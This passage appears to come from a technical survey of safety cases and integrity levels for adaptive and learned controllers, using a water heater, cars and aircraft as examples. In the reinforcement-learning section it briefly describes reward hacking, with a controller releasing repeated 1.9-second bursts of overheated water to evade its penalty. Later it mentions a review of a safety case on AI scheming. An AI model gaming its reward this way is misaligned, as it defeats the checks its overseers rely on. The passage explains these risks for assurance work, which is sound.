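Risk estimates can also draw on what happens in service. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an approach by Denney and colleagues that uses counts of events in operation to update an initial estimate. Suppose the heater's developer starts with an estimate of one overheating in 1,000 heating cycles and gives it as much weight as 1,000 observed cycles. If the heater then overheats three times in 1,000 cycles, the estimate rises to 4 in 2,000, double the original rate. The developer has to choose that weight in advance and decide what to do with the old counts when the heater changes its gains.

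Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, turn a fault tree for an automatic parking system into a network of conditional probabilities. Experts supply the initial probabilities. As the car drives, it enters the current weather, light and speed into the network, which estimates how far to trust the object detector. The paper also uses simulations to learn the boundaries of the operational domain. Engineers must check the results, because in one example, with certain light, heavy rain and a speed above 57 km/h, the learned rules place the car inside the domain when visibility is below about 2.6 km but outside it when visibility is better.

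An early proposal for aircraft engines goes further and lets the safety limits change. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, considers engine surge, a violent pulsation of the airflow that can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine. In normal flight, the controller keeps a 6.6% margin from the point where surge begins. If the aircraft is about to collide with something, maximum thrust may matter more, so in the paper's example the margin shrinks to 1% and the turbine blade temperature limit rises from 813 °C to 1,730 °C. A controller that could learn only within the normal limits would never find the settings for that manoeuvre.

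Their system would estimate the current and future risk of each hazard, decide which objectives matter most and search for suitable controller settings. It would try each candidate on a model of the engine and reject any whose predicted risk was too high. Each plan would have an expiry time, because conditions may change while the system is still calculating.

Much of this depends on work that engineers do before deployment. They must supply a list of hazards as complete as they can make it, the goals the system will rank, and a model of how each setting affects the engine. Kurd and colleagues distinguish "unexpected" conditions from "unknown" ones. A severely overheated turbine blade is unexpected, because regular maintenance should prevent it, but engineers can foresee it and include it in their analysis. The safety argument covers conditions of this kind.

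The engine model is the hardest part to justify. Small changes in the engine can make the model's predictions much less accurate, so Kurd and colleagues suggest updating it through online learning. The developer would then need a safety argument for the learning model as well as for the controllers whose settings it checks.

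## From risk assessment to functional safety requirements

After the hazard analysis, the developer knows that the heater's outflow must not stay above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds, and what could cause it to do so. The engineer building the cut-off needs a more exact instruction, which the functional safety requirement provides. It specifies what the function must do, how much time it has, what safe state it must reach, and how dependably it must work (the integrity target).

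The hazard determines the time limit. If the temperature sensor takes 0.6 seconds to register a rise, the electronics take 0.1 seconds, and the valve takes 1 second to close, the cut-off uses 1.7 of its 2 seconds. A valve that took 1.5 seconds would make the cut-off too slow, even if the valve never broke.

In the heater's safe state, the outlet valve is closed and the heating element has no power. The valve has to close because hot water already in the tank would otherwise keep flowing out after the power is cut. The cut-off should also hold this state until a person resets it, or the heater could overheat again every few minutes. An aircraft in flight cannot safely shut down, so its requirement has to specify a reduced mode in which the crew can still fly and land.

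### Setting the integrity target

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. In its method, the risk reduction that a safety function must provide is the ratio of the risk without the function to the tolerable risk.

The following figures for the heater are illustrative. Without a cut-off, the outflow overheats 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years. Each overheating is a demand on the cut-off. The chance that somebody has a hand under the tap at the time is 0.1, and the developer assumes that anybody who does gets scalded. The tolerable rate is 0.00002 injuries per heater per year, or two a year among 100,000 heaters.

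- Risk without the cut-off: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 injuries a year
- Required reduction: 0.01 ÷ 0.00002 = 500
- Highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (PFD): 1 ÷ 500 = 0.002

The developer then looks up the safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508 has one scale for functions that face a demand no more than once a year, and another for functions that face demands more often or work continuously:

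| SIL | PFD, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A PFD of 0.002 falls in SIL 2. The requirement should include the PFD as well as the SIL, because a cut-off with a PFD of 0.009 is also SIL 2 but would allow 4.5 times the tolerable number of injuries. If a hazard needs a risk reduction factor of more than 100,000, even a SIL 4 function is not enough, and the developer has to add other protection or change the design.

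For hardware, the PFD is roughly the fraction of time that the cut-off is broken without anyone knowing. Suppose it fails unnoticed 0.004 times a year and a technician tests it once a year. Each failure then goes undetected for half a year on average, so the PFD is 0.004 × 0.5, or 0.002.

The calculation also assumes that the cut-off fails independently of whatever caused the overheating. If one overheating in 100 came from a fault in a sensor that the cut-off shared with the controller, the cut-off would miss at least that one. Its PFD would then be at least 0.01, which is five times the limit.

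### A demand rate that the tuner can change

Now the manufacturer installs a more aggressive tuner, which tends to set large gains to reach the setpoint sooner. Overheating demands rise from 0.1 to 1 a year. The risk without the cut-off is then 0.1 injuries a year, so the required risk reduction is a factor of 5,000 and the PFD must be at most 0.0002, which falls in SIL 3.

The cut-off has the same sensor, valve and code as before, and it would still pass every test it passed at the factory. But with a PFD of 0.002, it now allows 0.0002 injuries a year, ten times the tolerable rate. Testing it every five weeks instead of every year would reduce the PFD to about 0.0002, but that would not make it a SIL 3 function, because SIL 3 also has stricter requirements for the design and software.

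Diemert and Weber's Type 0 example therefore needs a qualification. An independent cut-off makes any gains acceptable only if it is dependable enough for the demands those gains produce. The safety case assumes a certain demand rate, and the tuner can invalidate that assumption without interfering with the cut-off.

The developer could bound the demand rate by restricting the tuner to gains that analysis has shown to overshoot rarely. Monitoring the rate is harder, because a single heater has so few demands. At one demand a year, a rule that stops the tuning after two trips of the cut-off within a year would act on only about 26% of heaters in their first year. Pooled data work much better, because among 1,000 heaters, a rise from 0.1 to one demand per heater a year would increase the trips from about 8 a month to about 83.

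Alternatively, the developer could design a cut-off for any demand rate. If demands are constant, a failure of the cut-off leads almost immediately to overheating. The tolerable rate of such failures is 0.00002 ÷ 0.1, or 0.0002 a year, which is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and falls in SIL 3. The heater would also need a self-test that shuts it down after the first overheating the cut-off misses, since otherwise one failure could lead to repeated overheating. With this cut-off, the tuner can set any gains without breaching the injury limit.

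### The requirements written out

If the developer keeps the SIL 2 cut-off, the parts that cause demands must together stay within the demand rate of 0.1 a year. In the version below, a neural network controls the power and a tuner changes the network's settings. Together, the network and tuner are allowed to cause half of those demands, and the other half is for hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks closed.

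| | Cut-off | Tuner | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | When the outflow exceeds 90 °C, close the outlet valve and disconnect the element | Install only approved settings, and restore the factory settings after any trip of the cut-off | Keep the outflow at or below 90 °C for every inflow in the operational domain |
| Time | Complete both actions within 2 seconds | Restore the settings before the element gets power again | Issue a new power command every 0.1 seconds |
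| Safe state | Valve closed and element off until a person resets them | Factory settings, with no tuning until a technician has reviewed the trip | Zero power if no valid command arrives for 0.5 seconds |
| Integrity | PFD of at most 0.002 (SIL 2), for up to 0.1 demands a year | With the controller, at most 0.05 demands a year | With the tuner, at most 0.05 demands a year |

A limit of 0.05 demands per year is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which lies in the SIL 1 band for continuous functions. The developer who relies on the network and the tuner to keep demands this rare has given them a safety function. At ten heating cycles a day, they may cause at most one overheating in about 73,000 cycles. The SIL 3 cut-off costs more but removes the need to show that they meet this limit, which is usually harder than justifying a better valve.

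### Levels for cars and aircraft

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A, the lowest, to D. Analysts rate each hazardous situation for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is how much of the time the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily the driver or someone else could prevent the harm, and C3 is the hardest to control.

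Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM ("quality management") and needs no special safety measures under ISO 26262. A steering system that swerves at full force on a motorway would score S3, E4 and C3, which would make it ASIL D.

Aircraft developers first classify a failure by the severity of its consequences, from no effect to catastrophic. A catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The severity also sets a design assurance level, from E up to A, which determines which objectives of DO-178C, the aviation software guidance, the developer must meet. Giving an adaptive controller authority over more of the aircraft's control surfaces could raise the level, because its failures might then do more damage. A more active tuner would not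 change the level by itself.

### Ratings that shift as a system adapts

The heater's exposure figure of 0.1 holds only if overheating and hand-washing are unrelated. A tuner that learned when people use hot water, and heated fastest then, would make the two coincide more often. If exposure rose to 0.5 with the demand rate still at 0.1 a year, the PFD limit would fall to 0.0004, and the cut-off would again have to meet SIL 3.

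Controllability can shift too. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe a lane-keeping system with a limit on how hard it can steer. No driver could correct a swerve at full force, so the limiter has to meet ASIL D. It is a simple mechanism that doesn't need to understand the camera image. Within the limit, the driver can easily correct a drift out of the lane, so controllability is C1 and the drift usually gets only QM. (With C1, the total gives QM only if severity and exposure add up to 5 or less.)

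Suppose such a system adapts by raising its own steering limit on sharp bends. The C1 rating depended on the old limit. If drivers can no longer overpower the steering, controllability becomes C3, and a drift previously rated S2, E3 and C1 goes from QM to ASIL B. The same could happen with an unchanged limit if the system learned to steer so well that drivers stopped paying attention. Exposure would rise if the system learned to cope with rain and people began using it in wet weather.

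Werling and colleagues describe BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They explain that dividing the work between limiter and driver no longer works at this level of automation, because the driver is only a limited fallback. The components that detect danger and react to it must then provide most of the safety.

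A developer can keep the ratings valid by preventing the adaptive component from changing anything they depend on. In the lane-keeping system, that means setting a fixed steering limit. Driver attention and patterns of use are harder to hold constant, so the developer would have to measure them in service and repeat the assessment when they change.

### Do integrity levels measure anything in software?

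The PFD calculation works for valves and relays because they wear out, and records from many similar parts give a fairly stable failure rate. Software doesn't wear out, but a coding error gives the same wrong result every time its triggering input arrives. IEC 61508 deals with such systematic failures through careful development. A higher safety integrity level requires more rigorous analysis, design and verification, as *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes for ASILs, but it doesn't provide a measured failure rate.

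Critics object that it is circular to call software SIL 3 because its developers followed the SIL 3 process. Two teams could write identical code, one under the SIL 1 process and the other under SIL 3, and the programs would fail equally often.

Defenders can answer that the SIL 3 team would have better grounds for trusting its code, and that failure rates can hardly be measured at the highest levels. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that claiming SIL 4 from use alone would take 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one unit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise hold that testing alone is not enough where very high confidence is needed, and that developers must thoroughly understand the system. This is a good reason to require rigour, but it doesn't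 show that each extra level of rigour makes failures ten times rarer.

The defence is weaker for learned components, because developers usually lack a thorough understanding of a network's weights.

Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned component's errors as random and counting them toward the same limit as hardware failures. If the heater's cut-off used a small network to estimate the outflow temperature, the developer might divide the cut-off's PFD of 0.002 into 0.0015 for the hardware and 0.0005 for the network. About 6,000 representative overheatings without a miss would support the network's share with 95% confidence. The integrity target for this part of the system would then rest on a measurement, which would hold only while the network and its surroundings stayed like those in the test.

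*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, is more pessimistic. It contrasts the typical accuracy target for AI models, 80–99%, with the hazard rates that SILs allow, which are below 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4, and gives this as the reason railways do not use AI for such functions. The two figures have different units, though. A network that classifies ten images a second with 99% accuracy makes 360 errors an hour, and the number that lead to a hazard depends on the rest of the system.

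Werling and colleagues show how much the rest of the system can contribute. In their example, three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. From these counts, the estimated chance that the combined system misses a pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops. The estimate from the separate sensors depends on their failing independently. Werling and colleagues justify this assumption by using a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, but heavy fog could still affect more than one of them.

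### Integrity levels in the standards for AI

Braband and Schäbe argue that the method for setting a SIL works for any control system, since it treats the system as a black box. A learned component changes how the developer shows that the SIL is met. IEC 61508 gives only brief advice on this. It lists both dynamic reconfiguration and the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe take both entries to be about how a system reacts to its own faults. On that reading, the entries don't rule out a learned controller in normal operation, but they do count against a tuner that changes the settings to work around a broken sensor.

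ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report that gives more detailed guidance, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It keeps the existing levels and adds two classifications. The usage level describes the AI's role:

- **A:** it is part of a safety-related system, either making decisions (A1) or in a supporting role such as diagnostics (A2).
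- **B:** developers use it only while building such a system.
- **C:** it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** it is separate and cannot affect the safety function.

The technology class describes how far known methods can show that the AI is safe. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as more verification. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. A neural network can span several classes, because its program libraries may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

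TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the heater's tuner does. Its sample classification table allows learning during operation only at Level D. The report could therefore rule out online learning for a tuner that Diemert and Weber would class as Type 0, despite the independent cut-off. To claim Level D, the developer would have to show that the tuner cannot affect the safety function, for example by setting fixed limits on the gains or designing the cut-off for any demand rate.

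ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts, is due to turn this guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project entry describes Part 1 as for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, which suggests that those standards will still set the SIL. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

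For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also keeps the existing integrity levels. Hazard and risk analysis are outside its scope, so analysts still determine the ASIL for the vehicle under ISO 26262 and then assign safety requirements to the AI system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies the approach to estimating a battery's charge, explains that ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function, the parts without AI, and any AI components that are not models. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the rest. Because uses of AI vary, it relies on an assurance argument written for each project instead of a fixed list of techniques for each level. A full international standard is at an early stage. ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* as a preliminary work item in March 2026.

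Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives a requirement for a network that detects stop signs. Vehicle-level analysis sets how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this limit with the number of signs the car will encounter, the camera's frame rate and the car's stopping distance. From these, they require the network to detect a sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one lies within 80 metres.

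Werling and colleagues criticize ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. They argue that neither of those two standards explains how to do this once the driver is no longer watching the road. ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they identify, but a perception system will always miss an occasional pedestrian. With BMW's framework, developers instead estimate how often each component fails, simulate the complete system in hazardous scenarios, and check whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

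## How the argument for a learned component is put together

The heater's neural network and its tuner may together cause at most one overheating in about 73,000 heating cycles. The developer has to argue that the trained network keeps to this limit. Nobody can trace the limit to particular weights, so the argument has to rest on the data, the training and the tests.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building such an argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method for components that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

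### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS has six stages, each with its own argument pattern. A pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks that the developer fills in with details of the component. Together, the completed patterns form a safety case for the component, which becomes one branch of the safety case for the whole system.

| Stage | Main input | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements, and descriptions of the system and its surroundings | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it | The arguments from the other five stages |
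| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | The requirements on the model capture what the component must do | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The model's requirements | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Checks on the data and a log of their collection |
| 4. Model learning | Development data and internal test data | The team developed the model suitably, and it passes the internal tests | Development log and test results |
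| 5. Verification | The finished model and separate verification data | The model meets its requirements on inputs the developers did not use | Independent tests and sometimes proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model and the target hardware | The model still meets the safety requirements inside the real system | Integration tests and a plan for monitoring |

In the scoping stage, the stop-sign detector receives three requirements. It must detect nearby signs in 95% of frames, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The pattern explicitly assumes that the hazard analysis produced the right requirements. This assumption is the stage's weak point, because if the heater's analysts never thought of a second tap halving the flow, the developer could complete all six stages without considering it.

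The developer then translates these requirements into measures that suit a trained model. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many of the real signs the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The detector must maintain this score in various levels of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

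A detector can meet the translated requirement and still fail an original safety requirement. Suppose it finds the sign in 92% of frames, never reports a false one, and misses the sign in the other 8% however low the team sets its confidence threshold. Its average precision is 0.92, which is above the required 0.90, but it fails the original requirement of 95%. Paterson and colleagues say that the developer must justify the 0.90 by showing that a detector that reaches it also satisfies the three original requirements. The safest way is to test those three directly as well.

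For the data stage, AMLAS lists four properties that the data should have. Relevant data resemble the inputs the component will receive in use. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not appear on British roads. Complete data cover all the conditions in the requirements, accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data contain enough examples of each class.

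Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, although some may be impossible. At 100 images each, the team would need up to 172,800 pictures of stop signs. The example data contain too little heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic images. The argument then depends on synthetic rain affecting the detector as real rain does. The list of conditions can also have gaps, and this one has no entry for falling snow.

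During model learning, the team trains many candidate networks and records why it chose each design. It then picks the candidate that best balances missed signs against false detections on the internal test data. This selection makes the result look better than it is. If 100 candidates each truly detect 94% of signs and their errors are unrelated, the best score on 1,000 test images will be about 96% by chance.

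AMLAS keeps the verification data away from the developers. Verifiers look for realistic but difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They can also add artificial fog to the images until the detector falls below its required score. In Paterson and colleagues' illustration, this happens at a fog level of 0.5, so the detector is robust enough if normal driving never exceeds that level. The weak point is the link between the artificial scale and real fog, because someone has to establish what road conditions a level of 0.5 represents.

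The last stage deals with differences between the laboratory and the product. The car's small computer may need a version of the network that stores its weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. The team also records its assumptions about the surroundings and plans how to detect when they stop holding. Use can still reveal new hazards. For example, a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue, so its developers returned to their hazard analysis.

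AMLAS does not solve the problem of weights that change after the heater leaves the factory. Paterson and colleagues plan to extend it to continuous assurance. They list monitoring, setting precise safety metrics, and justifying the data requirements among their open questions.

### When the component learns by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. The heater's controller could learn this way in a simulator, with a reward for reaching the setpoint quickly and a penalty for overheating. It would have no fixed set of labelled examples, because its actions determine which situations it encounters.

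*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning and calls the result AMLAS-RL. The main change is in the data stage, which now produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of three datasets. The four data properties apply to the simulator and the training plan. For example, an accurate simulator reproduces the real physics, and a balanced training plan makes the program explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice.

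The safety requirements also change, because a single action is seldom safe or unsafe by itself. For example, full power is safe when the tank is cold but dangerous a minute later. The requirements therefore apply to sequences of actions, and the team also records sequences in its log of faulty behaviour during deployment.

A further risk is reward hacking, in which the program earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. If the heater's penalty applies only after 2 seconds above 90 °C, the controller might learn to release repeated bursts of 95 °C water lasting 1.9 seconds. The developer would then have to correct the requirement as well as the reward.

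Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The development team ran 1,000 trials. A verification team then ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Development tests | Random verification | Starts near obstacle |
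|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but broke two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to the data stage and revise its plans. The failures are a good reason to give verification to people who try to find faults.

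The other results are weaker than they appear because the 20-step limit applies to every mission, but the tests report averages. If half the missions spent 1 step in an unsafe zone and the other half spent 30, the average would be 15.5, even though half the missions broke the limit. The reward formula also has a sign error as printed. It subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The low collision rate suggests that the program used the right sign, but an assessor needs to see the reward function it ran.

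### Organising the case by causes of failure

AMLAS follows the order of development. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, instead follows the path by which a learned component causes harm. For the heater and the second tap, the path is:

1. **Cause:** The training data contain only gradual changes in flow.
2. **Insufficiency:** The network reacts slowly to sudden drops.
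3. **Error:** Somebody opens the second tap, and the network keeps the power too high.
4. **Failure:** Nothing corrects the error, and the outflow overheats.

The safety requirement takes the form of a contract:

for every input i, if A(i) is true, then G(i, M(i)) is true

Here A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings, M(i) for the learned system's output, and G for the system's guarantee. The heater's assumptions would include its range of inflows, and its guarantee would be that the power setting does not overheat the water. Burton accepts that developers cannot prove such a contract for every input to a realistic system. They argue instead that the system keeps the guarantee often enough, weighting each input by how frequently it occurs.

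Burton combines four kinds of evidence for this: direct measurements of the failure rate, tests for particular weaknesses, safeguards that catch errors during operation, and improvements to the design or training data. They support one another. Suppose tests show that the network makes a dangerous error in one heating cycle in 10,000. A safeguard that cuts the power when the flow drops suddenly would have to catch more than 86% of those errors to keep overheating within one in 73,000 cycles, even if the tuner caused no overheating.

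This arrangement makes it easy to spot a known weakness that has no test or safeguard. In an AMLAS case, the same evidence would be spread over several stages. But Burton's analysis can cover only causes that somebody has thought of. A developer could use AMLAS to organise the work and the causal analysis to look for gaps in it.

Neither structure specifies how much evidence is enough. Burton argues that work on safety cases has not yet defined detailed criteria for evidence, and that machine-learning researchers improve individual measures without showing that these measures lead to an acceptable level of safety.

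### Templates for change and for less predictable AI

Adelard's safety case templates (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, learned sensors and changes over time. The template for change has three main claims: the agreed changes are adequate, the developer implements and deploys them correctly, and the organisation has a sound process for managing change. Under AMLAS, developers repeat the deployment stage for each update. Adelard's template adds an argument about the organisation that decides which updates to make.

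The template comes with a list of things that could go wrong, such as a system adapting too often for the change process to keep up. Adelard suggests monitoring the system's performance continuously and defining in advance the regions within which its parameters may change. For the heater, that could mean fixed limits on the gains. The list also includes the danger of not updating, since a version with a critical flaw may be riskier to keep using than a corrected version that the developer cannot get certified.

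*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers systems such as text generators and software agents. Developers often discover what these systems can do only after training them, and there may be no agreed correct answer to test against. An outside supplier may also change the underlying model, and the system owner has no control over this. Lee and colleagues propose patterns for four situations: finding new capabilities through testing, comparing risks when there is no correct answer, managing repeated updates, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold.

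The pattern for comparing risks differs most from AMLAS. Developers use it to argue that the new system is no worse than whatever people use now. That claim is only as reassuring as the existing system, which often never had formal certification, as Lee and colleagues point out. The heater's developer doesn't need this argument, because a thermometer shows whether the water is too hot. But uncontrolled updates could affect the heater if another company supplied the network and could change it remotely.

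### Looking for reasons the argument could fail

A defeater is a reason a claim might be false or inadequately supported. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish a rebutting defeater, evidence that the claim is false, from an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt the support for it. Suppose the developer claims, on the basis of simulations, that the heater's network does not cause overheating. A test on a real heater in which the outflow stays at 93 °C for 3 seconds rebuts the claim. Finding that the simulator models the water as perfectly mixed undercuts the claim, because real tanks can contain hotter and colder layers.

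After the real test, the developer has to change the controller or narrow the claim, but the doubt about mixing may only need more evidence, such as a comparison of the simulator with temperatures from several points in a real tank. That comparison becomes part of the safety case, along with the doubt it answered. Adelard held workshops with defence staff and outside experts to find defeaters for its templates, since the people who wrote an argument may share blind spots.

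Some methods keep a separate argument about confidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes one that attaches such arguments to three parts of a safety case:

- **Context:** Is the description of the heater's water supply correct?
- **Evidence:** Can the developer trust the simulation report?
- **Inference:** Would a good report be enough to support the claim?

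In each place, the developer gives grounds for confidence, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are small enough to accept. A narrow statistical margin on the simulation results would help with the second question, but not if the simulator left out the hot layers.

Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in the whole case. The simplest calculation shows why confidence falls as arguments get longer. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. But figures like the 95% are hard to establish, and *Addressing uncertainty* notes that these calculations depend on values that are themselves uncertain and subjective. Bloomfield and colleagues consider calculating confidence a research topic and expect most developers to judge qualitatively whether the remaining doubts matter.

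### Checking the logic by machine

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, but a valid argument can still have false premises. Rushby therefore proposes using software to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which leaves experts free to judge whether the premises are plausible.

Rushby's example is a self-checking pair, loosely based on the fuel computers of the Airbus A340-600. Two identical controllers receive the same sensor data and each calculate the output. A checker passes on one controller's output and raises a fault flag if the two ever disagree. The claim is that the output is correct as long as the flag is down.

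Rushby described the pair to a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviour for a case that breaks a claim. The description left the control rules unspecified, so the result would apply to any rules of that general form. The model checker found three ways for the pair to fail, and Rushby added an assumption to exclude each one:

1. Both controllers failed and gave the same wrong output, so the flag stayed down. The argument needs the assumption that two faulty controllers give different outputs.
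2. The controllers received different sensor data, but an error made their outputs agree. The argument needs the assumption that different inputs lead to different outputs.
3. Both controllers received the same wrong data and agreed on the wrong output. The argument needs the assumption that, when the inputs agree, they are correct.

The model checker proved the claim with all three assumptions, but it could again find a failure if any one was missing. Engineers therefore know what to investigate. They can look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, compare the controllers' inputs as well as their outputs, and analyse the part that distributes the sensor data.

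Suppose the heater uses two copies of the same neural network as a self-checking pair. Rushby's argument is still valid, but its first assumption is false whenever the fault comes from training. Both copies react slowly to the second tap and command the same excessive power, so the flag is not raised. The pair protects against a broken processor but not against a gap in the training data. To protect against such a gap, the second controller would have to work differently, for example by using a conventional formula.

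Machine checking also depends on someone writing the right claim. The model checker exposed a mistake in one of Rushby's claims, which had overlooked that the fault flag stays set after the error has gone. But if a wrongly written claim happens to be true, the software will still prove it. Imrie and colleagues' printed formulas for the delivery vehicle swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results match the intended meaning, so the mistake may be only in the paper, but an assessor should translate every formula back into words.

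Much of a learned component's safety case is beyond this kind of checking. A model checker can use "the training data represent the homes where people will install the heater" as an assumption but cannot test whether it is true.

### Independent review and the evidence for safety cases

Even a careful developer has reasons to find its own safety case convincing. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a published case for an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by the standards of conventional safety engineering. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that the published case lacked:

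- a definition of the system, including which parts the case covered;
- a structured hazard log, with the causes, consequences and severity of each hazard;
- a numerical risk target, and a classification of how critical the system was;
- links from each safety requirement to the tests that support it;
- an estimate of the risk that remained;
- measurable conditions that would end the case's validity.

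The developer may have had some of these documents but not published them. But without a risk target, a reviewer cannot tell how much testing is enough. A completed set of AMLAS patterns could have the same gap, because AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as an input. Hawkins and colleagues therefore warn against using it without other safety standards.

Critics often say that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Ready-made argument patterns could make this worse if developers treat them as forms to complete, and Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. Barrett and colleagues took up Leveson's suggestion that reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe. They describe this as a powerful way to counter the bias, but they reviewed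 only one safety case and did not compare their approach with another.

The evidence for AMLAS is also limited. Teams have applied it to software that recommends treatment for sepsis, to automatic braking for pedestrians and to wildfire alerts. In the sepsis project, it led clinicians, developers and safety engineers to define unsafe treatments together. Paterson and colleagues present these projects as evidence that people can apply the method, which is much weaker than evidence that it reduces accidents. Accidents may be too rare to compare directly, but researchers could plant known flaws in several safety cases and count how many each kind of review finds.

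## How good the learned component must be, and what testing can show

AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as given, so someone still has to turn that risk into a number that testers can check, such as the share of images in which a network may miss a sign. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a warning system on a taxiing aircraft. A camera films the ground ahead, and a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the pilots. They are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the alert matters mainly when they are distracted.

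### From the aircraft to a single image

Pai works downwards in four steps:

1. The safety assessment rates a malfunctioning alert as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows about once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree shares this limit among the parts of the system. The network and the logic that confirms its detections may miss a sign in at most 0.0002 of taxi operations, or 2 in 10,000.
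3. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and the pilots need 3 seconds to react. Together with the braking distance and the camera's range, this leaves time for 12 images.
4. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore misses the sign only if the network misses it in 7 or more.

If the network misses the sign in each image with probability m, independently of the other images, then:

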